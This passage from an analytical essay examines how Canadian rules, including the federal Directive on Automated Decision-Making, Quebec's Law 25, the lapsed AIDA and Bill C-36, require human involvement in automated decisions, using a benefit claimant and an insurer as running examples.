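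The deduction encourages departments to invest in audit trails and accurate data. These protect every applicant, whereas an officer who clicks "confirm" after forty seconds may protect nobody, so a department that invests in them has arguably earned some relief from the requirement for a human decision. But the main reason to want a person to decide is the severity of the harm from a wrong refusal, which good safeguards make less likely but no less severe. A department could also, in principle, qualify for the deduction without consulting anyone, because it needs 62 points and safeguards alone offer 67. The Treasury Board could keep the incentive but use the raw score to decide whether a human has to make the final decision, and the reduced score for everything else.

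### What the person in the loop has to do

The Treasury Board has changed its wording on human involvement since 2023. The table compares the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 version of the directive with the changes proposed in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), released for consultation that November. A deputy head is the most senior public servant in a department, and an assistant deputy minister usually runs one of its branches.

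| Subject | 2023 version | November 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human role at Levels I and II | The system may decide without direct human involvement | The system may still decide alone, but people take part in quality assurance and can override it |
| Human role at Levels III and IV | A human makes the final decision, and the process has "specific human intervention points" | A human makes the final decision, reviews the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness, and can override it |
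| Records of overrides | No specific duty | The department records overrides, complaints and unexpected impacts, and uses them to correct problems |
| Approval to launch | None at Levels I and II, the deputy head at III, the Treasury Board at IV | An assistant deputy minister at Levels I and II, no change at III and IV |
| Training | None at Level I, documentation at II, courses at III, recurring courses at IV | Training suited to each person's role at every level, recurring at III and IV |

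Under the 2023 wording, the officer with forty seconds per file would probably satisfy the rule, because she is an intervention point and makes the final decision. Nothing in the text requires her to open the medical evidence. In Baum and Laux's terms, the 2023 version makes her constitutive of the decision without requiring her to correct anything.

The draft requires more, because an officer who has to review a recommendation for accuracy needs the original documents to compare it with. If a department gave her only a machine-written summary, it could hardly claim that she had checked whether the summary was right. But the draft sets no minimum review time or maximum caseload, and it does not require the officer to form a view before she sees the score. A manager could nominally comply by adding a box to the screen that reads "reviewed for accuracy".

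At Levels I and II, the draft lets people override the system but does not require anyone to look at individual cases. Most overrides would therefore have to start with something like an applicant's complaint or a strange pattern in the quality checks, which resembles review after the fact more than supervision. The draft is still better than the 2023 wording, which did not guarantee that anyone could step in.

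Recording overrides is the most useful of the proposed changes, because it would let outsiders examine the quality of human review. If officers at a department handled 100,000 recommended refusals and overrode twelve, an auditor would want to know whether the software was very accurate or the officers were not reading the files. But if officers had to write an explanation only when they disagreed with the software, disagreeing would take longer than agreeing. That could discourage overrides, much as some managers did at Poland's employment service. Asking officers for a brief reason for every decision would remove the difference.

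The government took comments on the draft until January 8, 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, and the Treasury Board adopted an amended directive on June 24. The government's summary of the amendments mentions more transparency about systems and their impacts, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat confirmed in May 2026 that human involvement in decisions still increases at higher impact levels.

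The draft, however, is not a safe guide to the detailed wording of the current rule. In the adopted directive, the duty to consult lawyers moved from subsection 6.3.10 to 6.3.12, and the duty to analyse effects on different groups moved from 6.3.7 to 6.3.8, so officials reworked this part of the text after the consultation. The government's summary does not mention overrides or review for accuracy, so a department has to read the adopted directive to know exactly what its officers must do.

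### People at the other stages

Most of the directive concerns what people do before a system goes live. One official is responsible for all of it, normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, whose name goes on the assessment questionnaire. A parliamentary committee could call that official if the benefit system goes wrong.

Lawyers are the first people involved, because a department must consult its legal services at the concept stage, before it develops or buys the system. They must advise on whether the programme has the legal authority it needs, whether the process will be fair and whether a supplier's trade secrets would prevent the department from testing the product. Their advice comes early enough to stop a bad idea, but the directive gives them no power to veto it.

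The team must then explain the system's purpose in the questionnaire. Under the 2025 wording, a department must state whether it considered processes without automation and what would happen if it did not deploy the system. It must also state whether it will have a non-automated alternative ready in case the system is unavailable for a long time. The head of a benefit programme ought to ask these questions at the purpose stage, although answering them badly does not by itself block the project.

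In the data and testing stages before launch, staff must check that the data are relevant and accurate, and test the data and the model for unintended bias. For systems above Level I, the 2023 version and the draft also require a Gender-based Analysis Plus, the federal government's method for assessing how a measure affects people who differ in gender, age, disability and other characteristics. The draft asks departments to say where they lack the data for this analysis, which matters for a benefit whose applicants may have rare conditions.

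Under both texts, the department must consult outside experts from Level II upwards, with at least one at Level II and at least two at Level IV, and publish either the full review or a plain-language summary before launch. The expert can be an academic, a researcher from a non-governmental organisation, an official from another government institution or a contractor whom the department pays. Using a contractor is convenient, but one who hopes for more work may not want to recommend delay. The draft would have had reviewers examine the impact assessment as well as the system, which would have helped catch overly generous answers by a department to its own questionnaire.

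Departments had little guidance on how to run such a review until January 2025, when the Government of Canada published its *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, nearly six years after the directive took effect. The guide gives examples of the work experience experts should have, and lets a department accept a combination of education and experience instead. It also requires experts to hold a security clearance or be able to get one, which is reasonable for sensitive systems but limits who can take part.

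A system's impact level determines who must approve its launch. In both texts, the Treasury Board approves Level IV systems, so ministers share responsibility for them. The draft would also have an assistant deputy minister approve systems at Levels I and II. This change is small but valuable, because every launch would then have a senior official on record as approving it.

Once the system is running, staff must monitor its outcomes on a schedule. They must also review and update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. The secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people or are at Level III or IV, but lets the department set the interval. In the benefit example, a department could comply by reviewing annually and still miss a fault that began in February.

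The directive requires departments to offer applicants whatever recourse already exists, but it does not create an appeal where the law provides none. The draft would have added that recourse must be "timely, effective, and easy to access". From Level II upwards, the department would also have had to tell the woman the main factors behind the system's output and how officers had used it. If her refusal letter said that an officer had reviewed the recommendation against her medical records, she could ask for evidence of that review.

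### How near this comes to a human at every stage

The directive comes fairly close to requiring human involvement at every stage of a system's life. At Level III, it gives people specific duties at six of the eight stages in the earlier table: purpose, data, testing, release, monitoring and change. The other two are model design and retirement. For design, the questionnaire asks a department to describe its model and explain the choice, but nobody has to approve the score below which the software recommends refusal. Setting that score may be the most important policy decision in the project.

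Retirement gets even less attention. Neither the 2023 version nor the draft makes anyone responsible for deciding when to retire a system or what happens to pending appeals. The 2023 version requires departments to keep all released versions of a system's proprietary software components, and the draft extends this to all its software components. An appeal officer could therefore still find out which version scored the woman's application, if someone recorded it.

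The rule requires much less human involvement at Level I, where a system needs no outside expert and no analysis of its effects on different groups. This is sensible for a tool that doesn't affect anyone very much. But it makes an accurate rating very important, because the questionnaire used to measure the risk also determines how many people will look for it.

The directive falls far short of requiring a human at every stage of an individual case. At Levels I and II, no person has to see the application. At Levels III and IV, an officer makes the final decision, and the 2023 version's "specific human intervention points" could also put someone at triage or at the extraction of facts. But the text does not specify how many points there should be or where, so a department can choose the ones that cost least.

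This does little for the 9,000 applicants whose files are closed as abandoned after triage. The directive covers the software that sorted their files, but the final decision is the only stage where the 2023 version and the draft clearly require a person, and these files never reach it. A department that wanted to protect these applicants would have to make triage an intervention point voluntarily.

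The rule also assigns one impact level to the whole system, rather than assessing the impact on each person. Suppose a Level II system handles small payments that most recipients would barely miss, but one applicant may lose her flat without the payment. The directive treats her case like all the others. A single rating is easy to apply and predictable, but it cannot identify cases like hers, whereas an officer might notice them if reports of hardship were sent for review.

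Whether the directive secures accountability in Bovens's sense depends on what happens when a department ignores it. The responsible official is the actor and the Treasury Board is a plausible forum. The 2023 version also provided for consequences, allowing any measure that the federal law on public finances permits and the Treasury Board considers appropriate. The Government of Canada's draft dropped that section. The board presumably keeps its general powers over departments that break its policies, so the section may have been redundant. It would still be better for the directive to state the consequences, because the responsible official will read them there.

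### Whether departments comply

There is little public evidence on compliance. Each department publishes its own assessments on the open data site, but neither the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's description of the tool nor the government's timeline of its AI work gives a total or a breakdown by level. The breakdown matters more, because if most published assessments are at Levels I and II, the requirement for a human final decision, which is the part of the directive people usually cite, applies to few systems.

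To interpret the total number of published assessments, readers would also need to know how many automated decision systems departments run. Eighty assessments would be impressive for eighty-five systems but alarming for four hundred.

*Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), an international comparison of government policies, describes Canada's federal AI register as a public inventory of AI uses across federal agencies. The government calls the current edition a "minimum viable product", meaning a basic first version. Canada does well by international standards to have it. Only 18% of the countries in the index require disclosure of government algorithmic systems, the worst result on any of its indicators, and Canada is among them because the directive requires publication. However, the index credits countries for having such a rule, which doesn't show that their departments follow it.

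The register also differs from the directive in scope, because it lists uses of AI while the directive covers automated decision systems of any kind. A benefit system built entirely from hand-written rules needs an impact assessment but may not belong in the register, while a tool that summarizes news articles for staff belongs in the register but needs no assessment. To find out which departments had failed to publish an assessment, someone would have to go through the register entry by entry, work out which uses affect decisions about people, and look for each one on the open data site. This search would still miss systems that use no AI.

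The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) explains that the government changed the rules to ensure that departments published the assessment and the findings of the expert review before launching a system. This suggests that the earlier wording had left room to launch first and publish later. The amendments also extended the directive to systems that departments use on their own employees, for instance in hiring and security screening. Until then, federal employees had less protection than members of the public.

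The Treasury Board has also fallen behind its own schedule. It had to review the directive every six months, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*. That would have meant eight reviews between April 2019 and April 2023, but it had completed only three by the end of that period. It then changed the interval to two years. This was probably wise, since officials consulted more than 30 groups for the third review and could not have done that twice a year. But a weakness in the rules can now last longer before anyone has to look for it.

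The secretariat team that oversees the impact assessment has called it a work in progress, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*. Changes to the tool complicate any study of compliance, because assessments from 2020 and 2026 answer different questions and their scores may not be comparable.

Some critics want a much stricter regime. *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the AI safety advocacy group AIGS Canada, tells the secretariat that oversight of advanced AI at federal institutions has critical gaps. The group asks for continuous monitoring, stronger human oversight, planning for different scenarios and mandatory safety cases, and compares these safeguards with those in nuclear power and aviation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that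 a system is safe enough for a particular use. It would require a department to show that its safeguards work, whereas the present questionnaire mostly asks whether they exist. This would be excessive for a small Level I tool, but it seems reasonable for a Level IV system, whose effects may be irreversible, especially as the Treasury Board has to approve the launch anyway and needs something to base its approval on.

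The government has answered such criticism only in general terms. Its summary of the 2025 amendments credits feedback from experts inside and outside government and reports improvements to testing and monitoring, which partly address the group's first request. The summary does not mention safety cases.

The secretariat's Office of the Chief Information Officer is responsible for overseeing compliance. It also maintains the questionnaire, helps departments interpret and answer it, and guides them through publication. Combining these jobs helps the office learn about new systems early, but an office that helped a department reach its rating is poorly placed to say later that the rating was too low. Having an outside auditor re-score a sample of published assessments would be a better test and would not cost much. The auditor could start with the systems that fell from Level III to Level II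 because of the 15% deduction.

The 2024 draft would have required the secretariat to publish an annual summary of what departments report. That would have supplied the missing totals, but even complete assessment figures would only describe what departments planned before launch. Finding out whether officers at Levels III and IV really decide anything would also require data on how often they override the system, how long they spend on each file and how many of their decisions applicants later get overturned.

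## Human involvement in Canadian legislation

The federal directive binds only departments, so it would not help the woman if a private insurer had refused her disability claim. Canadian legislators have tried two designs that reach private companies. Quebec lets a person take her case to an employee if software alone decided it, but this right may no longer apply once an employee clicks "confirm". The federal Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which never passed, would have made companies have people oversee the important AI systems they ran, whether or not an employee signed each decision. It would have covered the insurer's software, but it would not have given the woman anyone to take her case to.

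### Quebec's right to reach a person

Quebec's Law 25 amended two privacy statutes, one for businesses and one for public bodies. The rule for businesses is section 12.1 of the Government of Quebec's *Act respecting the protection of personal information in the private sector* (1993). According to *Amended Private Sector Act*, the law firm Lavery's edition of the statute, Law 25 received assent on September 22, 2021, and section 12.1 took effect two years later.

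The section applies when a business uses personal information to make a decision "based exclusively on an automated processing" of that information. The business must tell the person this by the time it tells her the decision. If she asks, it must also inform her of the personal information it used, the reasons and main factors behind the decision, and her right to have the information corrected. It must give her a chance to submit observations to an employee "who is in a position to review the decision".

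Suppose the woman lives in Montreal and the insurer's software refuses her claim without anyone reading it. The insurer must tell her in the refusal letter that software made the decision. If she asks for the reasons and learns that the software misread her last payslip, she can send a letter from her employer to someone who can change the result. The same statute requires the insurer to use accurate information in its decision and to keep that information for at least a year afterwards, so she has reason to act promptly.

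The right is weaker than it appears. The employee must be in a position to review the decision, but the section does not expressly require her to review it, to do so by a deadline, or to explain her answer. Unless asked, the insurer only has to disclose that the decision was automated, so a claimant who has never heard of section 12.1 may not know that she can ask for reasons or submit observations.

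Public bodies have a parallel duty under section 65.2 of Quebec's public-sector act. According to a Government of Quebec guide, when they announce the decision they must mention, among other things, the right to submit observations. Businesses would be wise to do the same, since it adds one sentence to a letter.

Article 22 of the GDPR is stricter about when companies can automate decisions. A company can make a significant decision solely by automated means only if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. A Quebec insurer doesn't need any of these grounds to automate its refusals. But section 12.1 also covers minor decisions, so a Quebec claimant doesn't have to prove that the refusal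 affected her seriously.

Law 25 also gives people a role before any decision is made, even if an employee will decide every claim. The head of a business is in charge of protecting personal information but can delegate the job in writing. The business must consult whoever holds the job from the outset of any project to buy, build or overhaul a system that uses personal information. That person may, "at any stage" of the project, suggest protective measures such as training staff or making someone responsible for carrying the measures out. This comes closer to human involvement at every stage than section 12.1 does, although the statute does not say that the project team must accept the suggestions.

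### Whether a click counts as human involvement

The woman's rights under section 12.1 depend on the word "exclusively". *Law 25*, an explanation for businesses by the consulting firm Raymond Chabot Grant Thornton, defines an exclusively automated decision as one that technology makes "without any human involvement". If that definition is right, section 12.1 does not apply to the refusal when an officer spends forty seconds on the file and clicks "confirm". The insurer then owes the woman no notice, reasons or chance to reach a reviewer under that section, which leaves her worse off than if it had assigned nobody to look at her claim.

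The wording allows a better reading, in which the section depends on what the decision was based on rather than who issued it. If the officer saw only the recommendation and agreed with it, the refusal still rests solely on automated processing. If she read the medical reports and formed a view, it also rests on her judgment. European data protection authorities interpreted Article 22 similarly in their 2018 guidelines, saying that a company cannot avoid the article through token human involvement and that the person involved needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

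Businesses initially had to interpret the statute themselves. IAB Canada's *AI Disclosures* (2022), a guide from an advertising trade body, gave companies a set of questions to use until Quebec's privacy regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, said more. The commission has since made recommendations on AI in the workplace. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *New guidance from Quebec signals future direction for AI*, they include guidance on disclosure, fully automated decisions and algorithmic impact assessments. The recommendations can influence employers, but they do not change the statute, which still uses the word "exclusively".

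Even on the better reading, the woman would find it hard to enforce her right. The insurer decides whether its own officer contributed anything, and if it decides that the officer did, its letter to the woman will not mention section 12.1. She would then have no particular reason to suspect that software made the decision. To prove it, she would need to know how long the officer spent on the file and how often officers disagree with the software, but the insurer holds those records.

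### A credit score that the lender always follows

Human involvement can also be token when two companies each handle part of a decision. Suppose a credit agency gives a Quebec applicant a score of 580, and the bank's loan officers refuse everyone below 600. The agency can argue that it only supplied a number, and the bank can argue that an officer made the decision. If both arguments succeed, neither company owes the applicant anything under section 12.1, even though the score determined the refusal.

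The EU's Court of Justice decided a similar case, *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman credit, and she asked SCHUFA for the information behind her score. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions.

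The court held that SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if a lender "draws strongly" on that score to decide whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the woman would have had rights only against the lender, which probably could not explain the score. SCHUFA, which could explain it, would have owed her nothing under Article 22.

This test suits the bank example better than asking whether an officer was present, because it depends on how much the score influenced the result. Officers who depart from the score once in 200 applications clearly draw strongly on it, but this is less clear if they depart from it once in five, and the court did not set a percentage. A scoring company may also have to ask each customer how it uses the score before the company knows its own duties.

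A Quebec court could also treat the score as a decision, but European judgments do not bind it and section 12.1 has its own wording. Until a court or the commission settles the point, the bank and the agency each have an incentive to say that the other made the decision.

### Why the rule rewards a token reviewer

Suppose the insurer refuses 9,000 claims a year. If software decides them alone, and one claimant in ten asks for reasons and submits observations, the insurer has to respond to 900 people, which takes 1,350 hours at 90 minutes each. If an officer instead spends 40 seconds confirming each refusal, this takes 100 hours. If any click counts as human involvement, the insurer can save 1,250 hours a year by adding a person who contributes almost nothing to the decisions.

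The insurer could instead have its officers spend 12 minutes on each refusal, which would take 1,800 hours. Under section 12.1, neither this insurer nor one whose officers click after 40 seconds would owe its claimants a notice, so the insurer would gain no legal advantage from the extra 1,700 hours spent reading files properly.

The insurer's incentive to add a token reviewer depends on how many people use their rights. In this example, the two options cost the same if about 67 of the 9,000 claimants respond. If fewer do, full automation with a notice is cheaper. If a consumer group persuades enough people to ask for reasons, the token reviewer becomes cheaper, so the insurer gains a reason to evade the right when more people start to use it.

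Penalties could change this calculation. A business that breaks the Quebec statute can face a penalty of up to $25 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq's *How can employers balance recruitment and candidate privacy*. An insurer would hesitate to risk that penalty to save 1,250 hours only if it expected the regulator to check whether the human reviewer had done more than click.

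A simpler solution is to drop the word "exclusively". Bill C-27, the federal bill that contained the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, also contained a new privacy law covering technology that "assists or replaces" human judgment, the same test as in the federal directive. That law would have applied despite the officer's click, and it would have let people ask for an explanation of a prediction, recommendation or decision that could affect them significantly.

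However, explaining a decision does not require anyone to review it. On November 30, 2023, a witness asked a House of Commons committee to let consumers have a human at the company review automated decisions, as in Quebec, according to openparliament.ca (2023), which republishes parliamentary records. Combining the federal test with Quebec's human reviewer would have protected the woman whether the insurer used a token officer or none.

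### Duties on whoever builds or runs the system

The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 to regulate "high-impact" AI systems in international and interprovincial trade. AIDA excluded federal institutions, so a benefits department would have followed only the directive, but a company that sold the department its software could still have had duties under AIDA.

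*Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) compares the original text with the later changes. In the 2022 version, a person was responsible for a system if they designed it, developed it, made it available or managed its operations. Responsible persons had to assess whether the system was high-impact, reduce the risks of harm and biased output, check that their measures worked and keep records. None of these duties mentioned human oversight, and the bill left the definition of "high-impact" to future regulations.

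The government tried to fill in the details with a companion document on March 13, 2023, as Deeth Williams Wall's *Government of Canada Publishes a Companion Document* reported. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, says that developers must design high-impact systems so that the people running them can "exercise meaningful oversight", which includes making a system interpretable enough for its setting. The document also gives examples of measures for four activities in a system's life cycle.

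| Activity | What it includes | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Setting objectives, choosing data needs and methods | Decide whether AI is appropriate at all, look for bias in the choice of data, decide how interpretable the system must be |
| Development | Processing data, training, changing and testing the system | Document the data and models, validate the system, build in ways for people to oversee it, document its limits |
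| Making available | Selling, publishing or otherwise releasing a working system | Keep proof that the earlier work was done, tell users about limits and proper uses, assess the risks of this kind of release |
| Managing operations | Starting, supervising, adjusting and stopping the system | Log and monitor its output, ensure adequate human oversight, intervene when necessary |

Different companies may carry out these activities. In the document's example, a university researcher publishes a model, Firm A turns it into a high-impact system, and Firm B uses the system. The researcher has no duties. Firm A must test the system and explain its limits, and Firm B must use it appropriately and monitor it. Firm B is liable for harm only if it neglected its own duties.

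The bill placed the duties on businesses, not on a single engineer or claims officer. The document says that individual employees would not be responsible for the obligations of the business as a whole.

Companies would have had about two years to prepare after the bill passed. The government planned six months of consultation, twelve months to draft regulations, three months to consult on the draft and three months before the rules took effect. If the bill had passed on the last day of the parliamentary session in January 2025, its duties would not have started before January 2027. For the first few years, the government intended to focus on education and voluntary compliance.

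### How near the 2023 amendments came to a human at every stage

Human oversight entered the proposed text in November 2023, when the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent a parliamentary committee a letter with a long set of amendments. The letter listed seven classes of high-impact use, including hiring, health care, policing and decisions about whether to provide someone with a service, at what cost and with what priority (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2023). Priority covers triage, so a private insurer that used software to send some claimants to a slower queue could have had duties even if an officer decided every claim.

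Whoever first made a high-impact system available would have had to include features that allow human oversight. Whoever managed its operations would have had to "ensure that humans are, in accordance with the regulations, overseeing the system's operations". Both duties would also have applied to general-purpose systems, such as large language models. The table compares the duties for high-impact systems with the eight stages of a benefit system's life described earlier.

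| Stage | Main duty in the amendments | Does the text expressly require a person to take part? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Assess the harm that intended and foreseeable uses could do | No |
| Data | Establish measures for the data used to develop the model | No |
| Model | Reduce the risk of biased output, describe the model on a "model card", include oversight features in the system | No, but people must be able to oversee the finished system |
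| Testing | Test whether the safeguards work and the system is reliable | No |
| Release | Give the operator a manual | No |
| Monitoring | Have humans oversee operations, and stop the system if it has caused serious harm, until new safeguards are in place | Yes |
| Change | Treat a system as new if the change creates different risks or weakens the safeguards | Only as for a new system |
| Retirement | No specific duty | No |

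At the other stages, the amendments did not require a person to approve the choice of data or the score below which the software recommends refusal. People would still have done the work, because a company cannot assess harm without staff, but the company could have met its testing duty with an automated test suite if it kept records of the results.

The amendments partly made up for this with a written "accountability framework". Companies that made high-impact systems available or ran them would have had to describe the roles, responsibilities and reporting lines of everyone who contributed to that work, and the training those people needed. This resembles the least demanding version of the rule discussed earlier, in which each stage has an owner. A new AI and Data Commissioner could have demanded the framework and made non-binding recommendations to correct it.

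The duties were strongest when one company supplied a system to another. For example, if an insurer had reasonable grounds to believe that its supplier had skipped a requirement, such as the oversight features, it had to make sure the requirement was met. Companies that supplied only a machine learning model for someone else's system had no human oversight duty, which makes sense because a model has no operations to oversee until it is part of a system.

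The amendments did not require anyone to review individual cases. "Humans overseeing the system's operations" could mean twenty officers reading every proposed refusal or one analyst with a dashboard, and the regulations that might have clarified this were never made. Operators had to let "users" give feedback on the system's performance, but the user of the claims software is probably the officer, so the woman would have had no clear right to complain that way. The amendments also gave her no right to appeal.

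Still, AIDA would have dealt better than Quebec's law does with the insurance officer who approves a recommendation in forty seconds. Its definition of an AI system covered predictions and recommendations as well as decisions, so an insurer could not have avoided the law by having an officer click to approve the software's output. If the officers approved every recommendation, the people overseeing the system should have noticed.

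### What critics and businesses objected to

Most of the objections did not concern human oversight. In April 2023, Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, described unease among members of Parliament and the public that AIDA was "nothing but a shell of a bill". He argued in *AIDA Companion Document* (Sookman, 2023) that the companion document did not answer the fundamental criticisms. A company might not be able to tell from the bill whether it applied to its systems.

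The amendments were meant to solve this. Sookman wrote in *Government proposals to amend AIDA* (2023), after the minister had outlined them but before he released the full text, that they were helpful but left many of the same criticisms unanswered. In particular, the government had not clarified how much risk made a system high-impact. The list of seven classes in the full text later partly resolved this complaint, because a company could check whether its use was on the list. But a harmless tool for scheduling job interviews might fall into the same class as software that rejects applicants. The government's answer was that obligations would be lighter for lower risks.

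In December 2023, civil society groups objected to how late the changes came. Their *AIDA Civil Society Letter to INDU HoC Committee*, published by the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association (2023), called the amended AIDA effectively a "fundamentally new piece of legislation". Witnesses who had already testified would have no chance to comment on it unless the committee invited them back. The letter also disputed the minister's claim that his department had held 300 meetings about the bill, and said the participants were mostly businesses.

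Another criticism concerned who would enforce the duties. At a hearing of the House of Commons industry committee (2023) on December 7, a witness said that the industry department could not be trusted both to promote AI and to regulate it. The amendments moved investigations and audits from the minister to the commissioner, but the commissioner would still have worked inside the department, and the minister would have kept the power to order companies to fix problems. The department would also have written the regulations that determined how much human oversight was enough. Because it wanted AI companies to grow, it might have accepted weak oversight, such as an analyst with a dashboard.

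Developers worried that the bill would make them responsible for how customers used a system after buying it, and the government responded by dividing the duties by role. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce's *AIDA Amendments Response* (2024) criticised the result as a "piecemeal approach" with countless unintended consequences. In September 2023, the chamber had recommended that Parliament consider separating AIDA from the rest of the bill to allow time for wider consultation.

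The chamber and the civil liberties groups wanted different laws, but both thought the government was moving too fast and consulting too little. Because the government had put AIDA and the privacy reform in the same bill, disagreement about one could delay both.

### How the bill died

Bill C-27 passed second reading on April 24, 2023, and went to committee, according to the Parliament of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022). The committee discussed it at 34 meetings between September 2023 and September 2024. The bill was still in committee when it lapsed at the end of the session on January 6, 2025. The House never voted on AIDA's final text, and the bill never reached the Senate.

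The minister had warned the committee that without AIDA, AI systems would remain unregulated in Canada "for many more years". He exaggerated, since privacy, human rights and consumer law already applied to many of them, but he was right that AIDA would have filled a gap. No general federal statute requires a private company to have people oversee its AI systems. Etemad reported that the government ruled out a successor to AIDA in June 2026.

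In September 2023, while the bill was in committee, the industry department published a voluntary code for companies that develop or manage advanced generative AI systems, which produce text, images or other content. One of the code's headings is "human oversight and monitoring." Companies that sign the code promise to watch for harmful uses after release and act on what they find. Developers also promise to keep a database of reported incidents.

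None of these promises requires a person to review a system's output before it affects someone. This is understandable for a chatbot, but it makes "human oversight" much weaker than a decision by an officer. The code also has no statutory penalty for a company that breaks its promises, and it would not cover an insurer's scoring model unless the model generated content.

### What Canadian law required in 2026

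Ontario's legislature passed the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, which covers public-sector AI, in November 2024. The Act provides for public bodies to disclose their use of AI, set up accountability frameworks and manage risks. It leaves regulations to specify which public bodies and uses are covered and how oversight will work, and its AI sections were to take effect only when the province proclaimed them. The Act therefore does not by itself guarantee that a person will review anyone's application.

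Ontario's privacy and human rights commissions published joint principles for the responsible use of AI in January 2026. A ministry can learn from them what the commissions expect when they examine a system, but they are not legislation. If a ministry's software refused an applicant a provincial benefit, the applicant could cite the principles in a complaint but would not be entitled to a human decision under them.

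The federal strategy *AI for All* followed in June 2026. In it, the government signalled that it would address the risks of AI through targeted legislation, as DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36* (2026) explains. A strategy creates no legal duties, so whether companies must involve a person depends on what the targeted bills contain. In July 2026, the government also opened a consultation on AI transparency and agents, which may lead to rules but does not itself require companies to change anything.

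One of the bills is Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which the Government of Canada (2026) presents as a way to protect people online, especially children. If it led platforms to employ more human moderators, it might help someone whose post had disappeared. It would be unlikely to help someone whose insurer had refused a claim.

The more relevant bill is C-36, a new private-sector privacy law that the government introduced on June 15, 2026. Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026) calls the bill the third attempt at such a reform in six years, after two earlier bills died. The Government of Canada (2026) describes it as a key part of its national AI strategy. Gowling WLG (2026) notes that it covers automated decision-making but includes no standalone AI statute, so it does not revive AIDA's separate rules for people who build and run AI systems.

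Under the bill, organizations would have to be transparent about their use of automated decision-making for significant decisions about people, according to a news report in FIPA's *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children’s data, right to request deletion* (2026). A new regulator, the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada, would administer the law. The transparency requirement would be an improvement on the current federal privacy act, which has no specific rule on automated decisions. But a duty to be transparent doesn't require a person to be involved in the decision. For example, an insurer could explain exactly how its software had refused a claim without anyone reading the file.

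Gowling WLG's *Bill C-36 timeline of developments* (2026) shows that the minister tabled the bill as Parliament prepared for its summer break, with the committee and Senate stages still to come. Parliament could use those stages to give people the right to have a significant decision reviewed by someone with the authority to change it, even if an employee has already clicked "confirm". Without such a right, a claimant in Manitoba, where the federal privacy act applies, might learn that software had misread her last payslip and still have to go through the insurer's complaints process to find someone who could correct the error.

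## The argument that human involvement secures accountability

None of the Canadian rules described so far gives the woman with the misread payslip a person at every stage of her case. People who want the law to do so usually appeal to accountability. Lazcoz and de Hert, for instance, regard holding humans accountable as the main reason to put a person into an automated decision at all. Set out in steps, the argument is:

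1. Someone must answer for every decision that affects a person's rights or interests.
2. A machine cannot answer for anything.
3. Only a person who took part in a decision can explain it and face judgment for it.
4. Therefore, a person must take part at every stage where the outcome can still change.

The first premise is hard to dispute for a decision as serious as refusing a benefit, and the second is almost as hard to dispute. Software can produce reasons for a refusal, but no tribunal can fine or dismiss the software, and under Bovens's definition an actor who cannot face consequences is not accountable.

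The argument depends mostly on its third premise, where the meaning of "someone" changes. In the first premise, "someone" can be a department or a company, but in the third it has to be a human being. The argument therefore requires some reason why an organisation is not enough.

### Why people want a person to answer

One reason is that people who take part in a decision know why it was made. An officer who read the medical reports can tell a tribunal why she gave little weight to a doctor's letter. Her director, who never opened the file, can only describe how the software usually works, and the log may record only a score of 43. But the officer doesn't know why an engineer set the cut-off at 50, and no one can explain that number unless someone chose it deliberately. The argument therefore calls for a person at every stage, not just at the end.

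Another reason is that people behave differently when they expect to have to explain themselves. When a department loses a case, it pays with public money, and perhaps nobody who worked on the system notices. An officer whose name is on the refusal has more reason to read the file properly.

The dignity argument holds that someone about to lose her income is owed the chance to describe her situation to a person who can understand what losing it would mean, even if that person is no more careful or accurate than an algorithm. Lazcoz and de Hert trace Article 22 of the GDPR to a 1995 European directive, and connect both to a worry that the legal scholar Daniel Solove illustrated with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which a man faces an authority that will not reason with him. Green (2022) accepts part of this argument in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He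 agrees that justice in individual cases needs human judgment when a decision depends on ethics and context, and cites studies in which people found it dehumanizing to have an algorithm evaluate them. He also concedes that a general right to a human decision may be unwise.

The dignity argument is a good one, but it doesn't justify requiring a human at every stage. The woman is owed a hearing before the final decision or on appeal, when she can say something that matters. Using software to check that her attachments uploaded doesn't seem to offend her dignity. Human involvement also doesn't guarantee her a hearing, since an officer who clicks "confirm" after forty seconds hasn't heard her.

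### A company that answered for its chatbot

*Moffatt v Air Canada*, the chatbot case mentioned earlier, directly tests the third premise because no employee took part in the conversation. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It answered that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page of the airline's website that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt spent $1,630.36 on two flights, applied within a week of the first booking, and exchanged emails with the airline for the next few months without getting the refund.

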